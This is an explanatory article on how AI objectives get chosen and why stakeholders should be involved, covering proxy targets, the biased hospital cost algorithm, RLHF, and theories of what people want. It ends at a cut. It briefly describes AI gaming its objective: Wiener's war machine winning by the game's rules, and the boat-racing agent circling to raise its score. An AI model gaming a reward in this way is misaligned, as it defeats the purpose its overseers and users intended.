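# Stakeholder participation in AI design and the problem of deciding what society wants from AI

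## What has to be decided when an AI system is designed, and who has a stake in it?

Stakeholder participation in artificial intelligence (AI) design means giving people outside the development team some influence over what an AI system is for and how it behaves. The influence can be slight, as when a company surveys people but can ignore their answers, or strong, as when a residents' group holds a veto.

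Stakeholder participation matters because of how engineers build most AI systems today. They give software many examples and a measure of success, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the software adjusts itself until it scores well. Somebody has to choose the measure, and that choice depends on a view of what the system should achieve. The people who will live with the system may hold other views.

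### Purpose and objective

A system's purpose is what it ought to bring about, stated in ordinary language, such as finding the patients who need extra care or giving people sound advice. Its objective is the measurable quantity that engineers train or tune the system to predict or improve. The objective stands in for the purpose because software cannot pursue "sound advice" directly and can only raise or lower a number. Every design therefore requires translating the purpose into an objective, and the translation can fail even when everyone agrees on the purpose.

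Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned early about giving machines the wrong purpose. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A darker example is a machine that learns from war games how to run a push-button war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules at the expense of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

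In the bottle factory, the "we" in Wiener's warning is a single owner, who would agree after the bankruptcy that the instruction was a bad one. Many AI systems affect thousands of people who want different things, so someone has to decide what the system should achieve before checking whether its instructions match that purpose.

### How a predictive system gets its objective

A predictive system uses past records to estimate something about a new case, such as whether a patient will return to hospital. It predicts one chosen item in those records, which data scientists call the target variable. But what people care about is often missing from the records. "Academic success" and "quality of care", two examples in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), can't be observed directly, so a college uses graduation instead and a hospital uses readmission. A team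 that wants to find patients with high "healthcare need" may predict the cost of their care instead. Cost is easy to look up, but it is very low for patients who need treatment and never get it.

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they chose the target, the outcome a model predicts as a stand-in for a concept. The interviews covered past projects and a hypothetical task. The textbook method is to define the concept, design a test for it, then collect the data. The interviewees mostly had to work in the other direction, starting with existing data, trying a target, then stepping back and trying another. Whether the target captured the concept was only one of their five criteria. They also wanted it to be simple, portable, feasible with the resources they had and easy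 for a model to predict. When a candidate failed on one of these, they might swap it for a different outcome or combine several outcomes into one.

The fifteen interviews show how a system's objective can change because one column of data proved easier to predict than another, and people outside the team may have no way of noticing the change. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each habit is.

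Testing the finished system does not reliably expose a bad choice of what to predict, because testers cannot observe the outcome that designers really want to predict either. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes how evaluators commonly pick one of several reasonable stand-ins and grade the system as if it were the real outcome, so the grade depends heavily on which one they picked. Worse, a system can pass while being very good at predicting something it should not predict, such as race or gender.

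### How a chatbot gets its objective

A chatbot runs on a language model, software that learns from a vast body of text to produce more text. For most of what people ask a chatbot, developers have no set of right answers to train it on, so they use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides this method into two parts. First, the model writes two answers to the same question, a human rater chooses between them, and developers use many such choices to train a separate "reward model" that can score any answer. Second, they adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

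A simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model, usually connects choices to scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to question x, and let d be the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′) between two answers. Then:

Probability that a rater prefers y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores mean that raters would split evenly between the two answers, and a one-point lead means that about 73 in 100 would choose the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the raters' choices. Developers use a reward model because it supplies rewards automatically, so they need to ask humans less often (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

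The chatbot's objective is to get a high score from a model that predicts what certain raters would choose. This differs from giving sound advice, because a rater who doesn't know the subject may prefer a fluent wrong answer.

Pairs of answers also do not show what the developer intended. Some companies set this out in a behaviour document, a written statement of how a model should act. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. It has a small set of hard rules that users cannot override and a larger set of defaults, which apply when the user has not asked for anything different. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) illustrates the difference with two requests. A hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb, but a user who asks the model to roast him can generally override a default against abuse.

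Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar role for its Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Both companies concede that a model's actual behaviour may fall short of its document. A behaviour document is closer to a purpose than to an objective, because it is written in ordinary language and developers still have to turn it into examples and scores.

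### An invented ambulance service

Suppose a town's ambulance service buys software to decide where its ambulances wait between calls. Everyone agrees that the purpose is to get help to people quickly. Out of every 100 calls, 90 come from the centre and 10 from the outskirts. The engineers propose two rules.

Rule A keeps the ambulances in the centre. Callers there wait 6 minutes and callers on the outskirts wait 26. Rule B stations some ambulances further out, and the waits become 9.5 and 14.5 minutes. To keep things simple, assume that everyone in the same area waits equally long. Which rule is better depends on how one measures "quickly":

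| Objective | Rule A | Rule B | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 8 minutes | 10 minutes | A |
| Longest wait | 26 minutes | 14.5 minutes | B |
| Gap between centre and outskirts | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | B |
| Calls reached within 8 minutes | 90% | 0% | A |
| Calls reached within 15 minutes | 90% | 100% | B |

Each of these is reasonable to measure. The last two differ only in a threshold that someone set, and that difference reverses the answer.

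An engineer can calculate the effect of the choice exactly. Moving from rule A to rule B adds 3.5 minutes to each of 90 waits, or 315 minutes in all, and takes 11.5 minutes off each of 10 waits, or 115 minutes in all. If one adds up weighted minutes, rule B is better only when a minute on the outskirts counts for more than about 2.7 times as much as a minute in the centre (315 divided by 115).

The twentieth minute of waiting for an ambulance may do more harm than the seventh, and doctors could try to measure the difference. Even if they found that rule A saves slightly more lives, a resident of the outskirts could still object that she pays the same taxes as everyone else and has a right to a tolerable service. A resident of the centre could answer that an ambulance service exists to save as many people as it can. Engineering facts cannot settle which of them is right.

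A team makes this choice even if it never discusses it. If a town writes "Minimise the average response time" in its specification, as it naturally might, it gets rule A.

### Who has a stake

Everyone who stands to gain or lose from that choice is a stakeholder. The term goes back to the Stanford Research Institute in the early 1960s. In *Strategic Management* (1984), Freeman defined an organisation's stakeholders as the people and groups that can influence whether it reaches its goals, together with those who feel the effects when it pursues them. Later writers have used this definition widely. Here, the AI system takes the organisation's place, so a stakeholder is anyone who can affect the system or is affected by it, whether or not they use it.

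Freeman was writing for managers, and he had a practical reason for including people whom a firm merely affects. Groups that had no power over a company twenty years earlier had since gained some, largely because the company had ignored its effect on them. A prudent manager would watch such groups from the start. Freeman explicitly set aside whether all stakeholders have an equally legitimate claim on the firm.

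Freeman's argument for managers is based on prudence, so it does not justify counting everyone his definition would include when applied to AI. A patient who never learns that software placed her ambulance is unlikely to cause the service any trouble, so designers guided only by prudence could ignore her. The case for counting her has to rest on what the system does to her.

People who never use a system are easy to forget when it is designed. Friedman, Kahn and Borning's *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with either. It notes that designers of computerised medical records often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, but gave too little thought to patients' privacy.

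Their own research group ran into the same problem when it mounted a large screen in an office to show live video of the plaza outside, hoping that the view would benefit the occupants. The researchers realised that people crossing the plaza were appearing on the screen without knowing it. They surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30, and found that more women than men were worried about the invasion of privacy, which they could not have learned by studying only the office workers.

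Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes technology companies, uses the term "impacted non-users" for people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it. Its example is the algorithm that determined students' A-level grades in the United Kingdom in 2020. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used the algorithm, and the students only received the results.

In the ambulance service, the direct stakeholders are the dispatchers who work at the screen, the crews who go where it sends them and the managers who read its reports. A team that asked only users would stop there. It would hear a good deal about confusing menus and shift changes, and perhaps nothing from anyone who had waited 26 minutes. It would miss:

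- patients and callers, whose interests differ between the centre and the outskirts;
- relatives and bystanders, who have to cope until the crew arrives;
- people who have difficulty calling at all, such as small children or those who don't speak the local language;
- hospital staff who take over the patients, and neighbouring ambulance services that may have to fill gaps;
- residents who have never needed an ambulance but pay for the service and may need it tomorrow.

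Some people, such as a dispatcher who lives on the outskirts, appear on both lists. The second list also has no natural limit, and Friedman and colleagues accept that for some designs every human being is probably an indirect stakeholder. They suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. They also want representatives or advocates for children and others who may be unable to speak for themselves. This is sensible advice about whom to consult, but it isn't enough to decide between the rules, because the 10 callers on the outskirts are the strongly affected group and the 90 in the centre are the large one.

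Polling all the callers would not obviously help either. If each voted for the shorter wait, rule A would win by 90 to 10.

### Whose knowledge, and whose wants

The advice to "involve stakeholders" conflates two questions: whose knowledge the design needs, and whose wants should count in deciding what the system is for. Guidance from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, separates them. According to the guidance, some groups have expertise that is valuable for the design but no needs of their own from the system, because they will never be its users or consumers. CSIRO recommends involving these groups as well as those who do have needs.

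Some people have knowledge that the design needs, some have a stake in the result, and many have both. A heart specialist in another country can say how quickly a patient's chances fall without treatment, but she isn't affected by where this town parks its ambulances. A retired man on the outskirts may have a great deal at stake even if he knows nothing about dispatching. An ambulance driver has both knowledge and a stake, since she knows which road floods in winter and would also like to get home on time.

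One way to tell the questions apart is to ask whether people would still disagree if they all accepted the same facts. Timing records can show whether callers on the outskirts really wait 26 minutes under rule A, and those who have read the records should prevail over those who have not. But people who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether 11.5 minutes for each of ten people is worth 3.5 minutes for each of ninety, and long experience of running ambulances does not make anyone's answer correct. The two kinds of question overlap a little, since what people want depends partly on what they believe. A resident of the centre who had assumed that the outskirts waited 15 minutes may change his mind on hearing that it is 26.

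Teams make mistakes when they confuse questions of fact with matters of opinion. A team that treats residents only as a source of information will collect their facts and then choose the average wait without asking what they want. Treating everything as a matter of opinion causes a different problem, because the team will end up taking votes on factual questions such as whether the road floods.

Smarter software would not remove the need to answer the second question. OpenAI makes this point in explaining why it writes rules for its models: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics and values. In the ambulance case, smarter software could help up to a point. Better forecasting might produce a rule C, with waits of 6 minutes in the centre and 14 on the outskirts, and nobody would have a reason to prefer A or B on waiting times. Finding rule C is an engineering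 problem, and it would be foolish to hold a public debate over A and B while C was within reach. But the service has a limited number of ambulances, so eventually every remaining improvement for one part of town lengthens the wait in another.

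## Why does designing an AI system take more than engineers?

Engineers know how to build software that scores well on an objective, but they usually know much less about the hospital or car dealership where people will use it. Many design decisions depend on that knowledge, at every stage from framing the problem and choosing the objective to labelling the data, testing the system and fitting it into a workplace.

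### Framing the problem

Data scientists use the term "problem formulation" for turning a purpose into a question that software can answer. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe this process at a large American internet company, where one of them worked on the data science team for six months in 2017.

A subsidiary referred to as CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold those details to dealers. The trade calls these people "leads". CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

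The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at salary, others at whether the dealer stocked the car the person wanted. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the person. Each dealer had its own rules, so the task became matching people with the dealers most likely to accept them. But few dealers shared their past decisions, so the team turned to credit scores instead. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as rough ranges. The business analysts pointed out that people in the trade considered approval much more likely with a score above 500. The task of finding good leads thus became predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500.

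The model never worked. Many people fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cutoff, and its predictions for them were little better than chance. CarCorp eventually halted the project.

If it had succeeded, the change of question would have mattered a lot to borrowers. Matching gave nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, whereas people with credit scores below 500 might now never reach one. But matching would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and the cut-off might have brought them customers they used to turn away. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is obviously fairer. They report that the staff based the choice on cost, available data and ease of prediction, and never explicitly debated its ethics.

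Nobody at CarCorp knew everything that the choice required. The analysts knew the lore about a credit score of 500, and the data scientist knew that the score ranges overlapped. Someone had to know that American law barred the company from fetching exact scores without each person's consent. Only the dealers knew why they rejected people, and they had little reason to say. The borrowers, who knew what a rejection meant for them, took no part. This was one project at one company, although Passi and Barocas saw similar patterns in several other projects there.

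### Choosing the objective: the hospital algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would cost the most.

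The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They had the risk scores, the data behind them and what happened to the patients afterwards, which outsiders rarely get together. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

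Their test compared Black and White patients with the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, then at every score R:

Average illness of Black patients with score R = average illness of White patients with score R

At the 97th percentile of the score, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

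When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients by cost instead of illness, the gap between Black and White patients almost vanished. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The software therefore predicted cost accurately, but cost was a poor measure of illness. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year because they had less access to it. The manufacturer had already left race out of the data, but that did not help.

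The usually quoted estimate of how many more Black patients a different objective would select comes from a simulation. The automatically selected group was originally 17.7% Black. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which nobody knows in advance, so a hospital should not expect the same result from forecasts of health.

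A more practical experiment changed only the objective. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, all without race, on two-thirds of the data. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest in the remaining third:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
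| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so the right model depends partly on whether the hospital mainly wants to treat sick people or save money. The programmes were partly meant to cut costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict total cost reasonable for that reason. But they add that the programmes save money mostly by preventing emergencies, which would make avoidable cost a better target than total cost even if the only aim were to save money.

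Health researchers had known for at least two decades that spending on Black patients was low for their level of need, so a specialist in access to care could have raised the problem before anyone trained a model. Doctors who later reviewed the scores did little to correct it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

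The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. With the researchers, it then tried an objective that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on their measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's check shows that the bias clearly went beyond one hospital, but it is still evidence about a single product.

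Engineers may now be able to catch some of these errors themselves. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three objectives using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, which would make checking much easier. But somebody still has to suggest chronic conditions as an alternative to cost, and think to compare Black patients with White ones.

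The hospital case is better evidence for consulting experts than for consulting the public, because researchers with unusual access to data found the bias. A patient who couldn't get an appointment knew why her medical bills were low, but she couldn't have known that software treated them as a sign of good health.

### Labelling the data and testing the system

A label is the answer that comes with each training example, such as "diseased" for a photograph of an eye. Whoever supplies it has to be good enough at the task. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied clinics in Thailand where nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, made a first assessment and sent the pictures to an eye doctor. Most nurses felt comfortable judging whether disease was present, but their ability varied. Software that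 learned only from their assessments would also have learned their mistakes.

Other labels come from records made for a different purpose, so the team needs to know how those records were made. Arrests are a common stand-in for crime, but they also reflect where the police were looking. Testing against the same records cannot reveal this, as Passi and Barocas point out, but a police officer or a resident of a heavily policed street could explain it.

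Testers also have to recognise suspicious results. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were statistically significant predictors. None of these has anything to do with strokes. They identify people who see doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who rarely do. A doctor reading the list might well have noticed the problem, which the statistics alone would not have revealed.

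### Fitting the system into a workplace

Thailand had around 4.5 million diabetes patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. That is about 22,500 patients per specialist, so Google had a good case for trying its eye-screening software there. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used it.

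The software was sensibly designed to reject poor photographs. But most of the clinics had no room that nurses could properly darken, and early on the system rejected about a fifth of the images. Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, sometimes missing a day's work, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease from photographs. But developers can't use that figure to predict how often a busy nurse will manage to take a good photograph.

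The nurses already knew about the lighting and the internet, but software engineers at Google had no particular reason to. This kind of knowledge is also the hardest to get from reading. An engineer who asks a chatbot today whether medical spending is a fair measure of illness will probably get a useful warning, because the research is public. But no library has a description of the back room of a clinic in Pathum Thani, one of the two provinces that Google names.

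### What builders say about failed projects

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), the American research institute RAND asked people who build AI systems why projects fail. According to TechSpot, its researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and academia, all with at least five years' experience.

The interviews pointed to five main causes of failure. According to TechSpot, the most common was that people misunderstood or failed to communicate what problem the AI should solve. The others were a lack of suitable data, a focus on using the newest technology rather than solving the actual problem, weak infrastructure, and problems too hard for AI. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* describes an example from the study in which managers ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They want the highest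 profit margin, but the data scientists may assume that they want to sell as many items as possible. In another example, a shopping website records which links people click but not what else was on the screen, so nobody can tell what the customers passed over.

RAND's ranking of the causes of AI project failure is based on interviewees' opinions. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most interviewees were engineers without managerial roles, who may be quicker to blame their bosses than their own work. Most coverage of the study repeats the claim that 80% of AI projects fail, but RAND cited that estimate and did not measure the rate itself.

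More recent work supports the view that the technology is often not the main problem. Kahn (2025) reports in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that the failures in the MIT study had less to do with the technology itself than with other factors. I would not put much weight on the 95% figure without knowing what counted as failure, since a pilot can be late, unprofitable or unused.

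Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) summarises a four-year field study by Karunakaran, Vendraminelli and Narayanan, who embedded themselves with software developers at a multinational fashion company. They compared two projects by the same team. A tool that helped to distribute products to shops succeeded, but a later tool to raise sales relative to shops' payroll costs failed.

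For the distribution tool, the developers needed to learn from about ten specialists who had the same boss, did the same work and saw it as central to their jobs. The payroll tool required the knowledge of nearly 200 store managers, who reported to different people, ran very different shops and often considered the developers' measure a side issue. Two projects are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The comparison does add to RAND's finding, because a team can accept that it needs outside knowledge and still fail to get it.

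### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that for most questions of public policy, experts can't write a complete specification at the start and then hand it to engineers. They contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with "wicked" ones, such as reducing poverty. A tame problem can be stated clearly, and one can tell when it is solved. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because how people describe it depends on what they think would fix it. People who attribute poverty to a lack of jobs, for example, describe a different problem from those who attribute it to poor schooling. Work on a wicked problem also has no natural stopping point, and the answers are better or worse rather than true or false.

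CarCorp's staff learned what they meant by "quality" only as they tried to measure it, so a specification written in the first week would have described a different project from the one they ended up with. This is a reason to keep people with different knowledge involved throughout.

Rittel and Webber also thought that every attempt at a wicked problem has effects that nobody can undo. This is less true of software. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm could change the objective and run the analysis again, though that did not change the years in which the old version had passed over some patients.

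### Collingridge's dilemma

Keeping people involved raises the question of when their advice is most useful. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have organised their work and investments around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

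This only partly supports consulting people early, though it is often taken as an argument for doing so. Early consultation can uncover what somebody already knows, as the Thai nurses knew about their lighting, but not what nobody knows yet, such as whether nurses will lose the skill of reading photographs after ten years of relying on software. Collingridge favored making decisions that are easy to correct over trying to forecast better. For an AI system, that means staying in touch with nurses and patients after launch and avoiding contracts that make changes unaffordable.

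### Do diverse groups solve problems better?

Hong and Page gave a mathematical argument for mixed teams in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). As an invented example, suppose there are four possible designs, which score 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a team is equally likely to start from any of them. Ann can turn the 40 into the 80 and the 60 into the 100, but she can't improve the 80. Bob can only turn the 80 into the 100. Alone, Ann averages 90 and Bob 75. Two people who think exactly like Ann still average 90, while Ann and Bob together always reach 100.

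The theorem generalises this under several assumptions:

- Everyone scores the designs in the same way, and one design is best.
- Nobody ever makes a design worse.
- No one person can reach the best design from every starting point.
- Whenever a design falls short of the best, somebody in the pool of available people can improve it.
- One kind of problem-solver in the pool has a higher average than all the others.

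A very large crowd drawn at random from this pool can include the same kind of thinker many times. According to the theorem, for some group size, a group drawn at random from the crowd will beat an equally large group of its best individual performers. In a large enough crowd, the best performers are all copies of Ann, so they all get stuck on the 80. A big enough random group contains every kind of thinker, so somebody can always take the next step.

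In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it, and showed that an extra condition would repair it. Her larger complaint was that the repaired theorem is trivial, because it assumes that the pool can always improve a design and that the best individual sometimes can't, then compares the pool with copies of that individual. She also argued that randomness, rather than diversity, explained the success of the random groups in Hong and Page's computer simulations. Singer defended the diversity explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019).

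Thompson is right that the theorem is no evidence about real teams. It leaves out the time people spend explaining themselves, and real experts are not clones. It does help show why a second person with the same training may add less than a weaker colleague who knows something different. But the model assumes that everyone scores the designs in the same way, so it doesn't apply when people want different things, as with the two ambulance rules from the previous section.

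### What wider involvement costs

The most obvious drawback of consulting stakeholders is delay. If a screening tool would save some people's sight despite its faults, each month of meetings leaves more patients waiting for a specialist. This harm is easy to overlook because the patients affected don't know that the delay hurt them.

People also understand the same terms differently. For *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) held two workshops, with eight and six members of the public, who imagined future AI agents and built models of them from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh. The researchers found that they could not assume a shared understanding of "agent" or even "artificial intelligence". They began each workshop with a short introduction, which they admit may have nudged participants towards the researchers' own views.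 The participants produced 14 artefacts, and the researchers needed a third workshop, with 43 officials, AI experts and others, to find out whether any of the artefacts could work.

Finally, sharing work can make it unclear who is responsible. After CarCorp's project failed, the data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst blamed the nature of the problem and unreasonable hopes of "magic". In the hospital case, the manufacturer chose to predict cost, the hospital used the score, and doctors could have disregarded it. Each had some reason to think somebody else had checked. A team can reduce this risk by naming one person to decide on the objective and recording the advice that person receives. The Stanford summary also suggests appointing a go-between to carry information between experts and developers, and giving developers enough management support that experts answer their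 emails.

### When a small technical team is enough

Some projects need only engineers. Suppose engineers at a data centre want to predict which of their hard disks will fail next month. A disk either fails or it doesn't, so the model's objective is very close to the engineers' purpose. They maintain the disks themselves, they will know within weeks whether the predictions are good, and a false alarm wastes a spare part, so a committee would only slow them down. RAND's interviewees also described problems so simple that a few if-then rules would have solved them without AI.

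A small team is enough when its members already have the relevant knowledge and can find and reverse their mistakes before those mistakes harm anyone else. The size of the system matters less. A short program that ranks applicants for housing may need advice from a wider range of people than a huge one that compresses video.

A team can easily misjudge whether it needs outside help. Predicting hospital costs would have looked like a purely technical task, with plentiful data and a clear measure of success, and the predictions were accurate. So even a team that thinks it can manage alone should show its objective to someone who does the work and someone affected by the system, and ask them how the system could score well and still get things wrong. This takes an afternoon, and in the hospital case the right person could have quickly explained the problem.

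## What does it mean to want something from an AI system?

Before a team asks people what they want from an AI system, it has to decide what will count as an answer. People give instructions, have reasons for them, and often behave in ways that match neither. They might also want something else if they knew more. Researchers often blur these differences. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of work on making AI systems act on human values, notes that the literature uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

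### Six things an assistant could follow

Suppose that Nadia stays up until one most nights watching short videos, and asks the AI assistant on her phone to help her stop. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things that a system like this could follow in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020):

- **Instructions:** the assistant does what Nadia tells it to do.
- **Expressed intentions:** it does what she means it to do.
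- **Revealed preferences:** it does what her behaviour shows that she prefers.
- **Informed preferences:** it does what she would want it to do if she were rational and informed.
- **Interests:** it does what is objectively best for her.
- **Values:** it does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that.

Suppose Nadia tells an AI assistant, "Don't let me use my phone after eleven." An assistant that takes her literally keeps the phone locked even on the night her father goes into hospital and her brother tries to ring. Gabriel gives the example of a boat-racing game in which software learned to maximise its score by circling forever without finishing the race.

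An assistant that understood Nadia's intention would let her brother's call through. But she may be wrong about how to achieve what she intends. She intends to sleep better and blames the videos, but the strong coffee she drinks at six is keeping her awake. If the assistant only carries out her plan, she will still sleep badly.

Her behaviour is no better as a guide. She has opened the video app on 27 of the last 30 nights, so an assistant that went by revealed preferences would find her more videos. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, although developers rely on them heavily. Nadia may be watching because she loves the videos, or because she is lonely, addicted or putting off tomorrow, and each reason calls for a different kind of help. To choose between these explanations, the assistant's designers have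 to assume something about how rational she is.

Relying on informed preferences would fix the mistake about coffee but not bad aims because, as Gabriel notes, following David Hume, a person can be fully informed and still want to harm herself or others. If Nadia is staying up to send cruel messages to a former friend, knowing more about the friend would only make the messages crueller.

Interests include health, education, relationships and autonomy, and Gabriel thinks that people disagree about these less than one might expect. An assistant that served Nadia's interests would not help her hurt herself. But serving her interests can still be wrong. After a late night, she might benefit if the assistant lied to her employer that she had flu, leaving a colleague to cover her shift.

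Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, partly because values can combine the other targets. The assistant could follow Nadia's directions in most things but refuse when somebody else would be harmed. In practice, though, it can only follow somebody's beliefs about value, and these may be bad. If Nadia's society believes that a husband should know whom his wife talks to at night, an assistant that follows this belief would tell Nadia's husband.

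*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to use, and proposes defining them as criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, Nadia may care about being rested only because it helps her at work, but care about being patient with her daughter for its own sake. Interviewers can ask her about past choices in which patience mattered, which makes values easier to collect but does not show that they are good.

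Engineers can also pick one of the six without meaning to. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the reward, the number a system is trained to increase, could stand for any of them. Inferring the reward from people's behaviour amounts to choosing revealed preferences, while methods that try to correct for people's biases come closer to informed preferences. What Nadia's assistant follows may therefore depend on which technique its developers knew best.

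### Preferences that depend on the question

Most of these targets assume that Nadia already has a preference and that the developers only have to find it. Psychologists have evidence that people sometimes make up a preference on the spot, and that the result depends on how somebody asks. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews this research, including an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

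| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

About half the gamblers chose each of these two bets. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% priced the long shot higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

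Someone who sticks to both answers can lose money indefinitely. Suppose he prices the long shot at 15 chips and the safer bet at 9, but prefers the safer bet. An experimenter sells him the long shot for 15 and then offers to swap it for the safer bet, which he accepts because he prefers it. The experimenter then buys the safer bet back for 9. He has lost 6 chips and has no bet, and the experimenter can repeat the same trades.

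The likely explanation is that naming a price makes people focus on the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments and ran new ones to address them, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers later eliminated them in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent.

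People who answer a survey about AI get none of that practice. The choice of format could also matter in training chatbots, since raters who pick the better of two answers might rank them differently if they scored each one separately. This doesn't mean that people have no real preferences. The format matters most when the options are close, as the two bets were.

### Wanting less because one has less

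A steady preference can still be a poor guide, because people learn to want what they can get. The social theorist Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may become "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people who grew up with more. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore judged welfare by what people are able to do, rather than by whether they get what they want.

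Suppose Nadia works two jobs and has only the hours from eleven to one to herself. She asks for help giving up the videos because it no longer occurs to her to want a free evening. An assistant that complies will take away her only leisure. In the invented ambulance service, residents of the outskirts who have always waited 26 minutes might likewise tell a survey that they are satisfied.

Overruling every adapted preference would be a mistake, though, because everyone has some. A 30-year-old man who gives up hope of playing professional football and comes to enjoy coaching children has adapted sensibly. Distinguishing his case from Nadia's requires a view about what people are entitled to expect, which cannot be derived from their preferences.

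### The same person on different days

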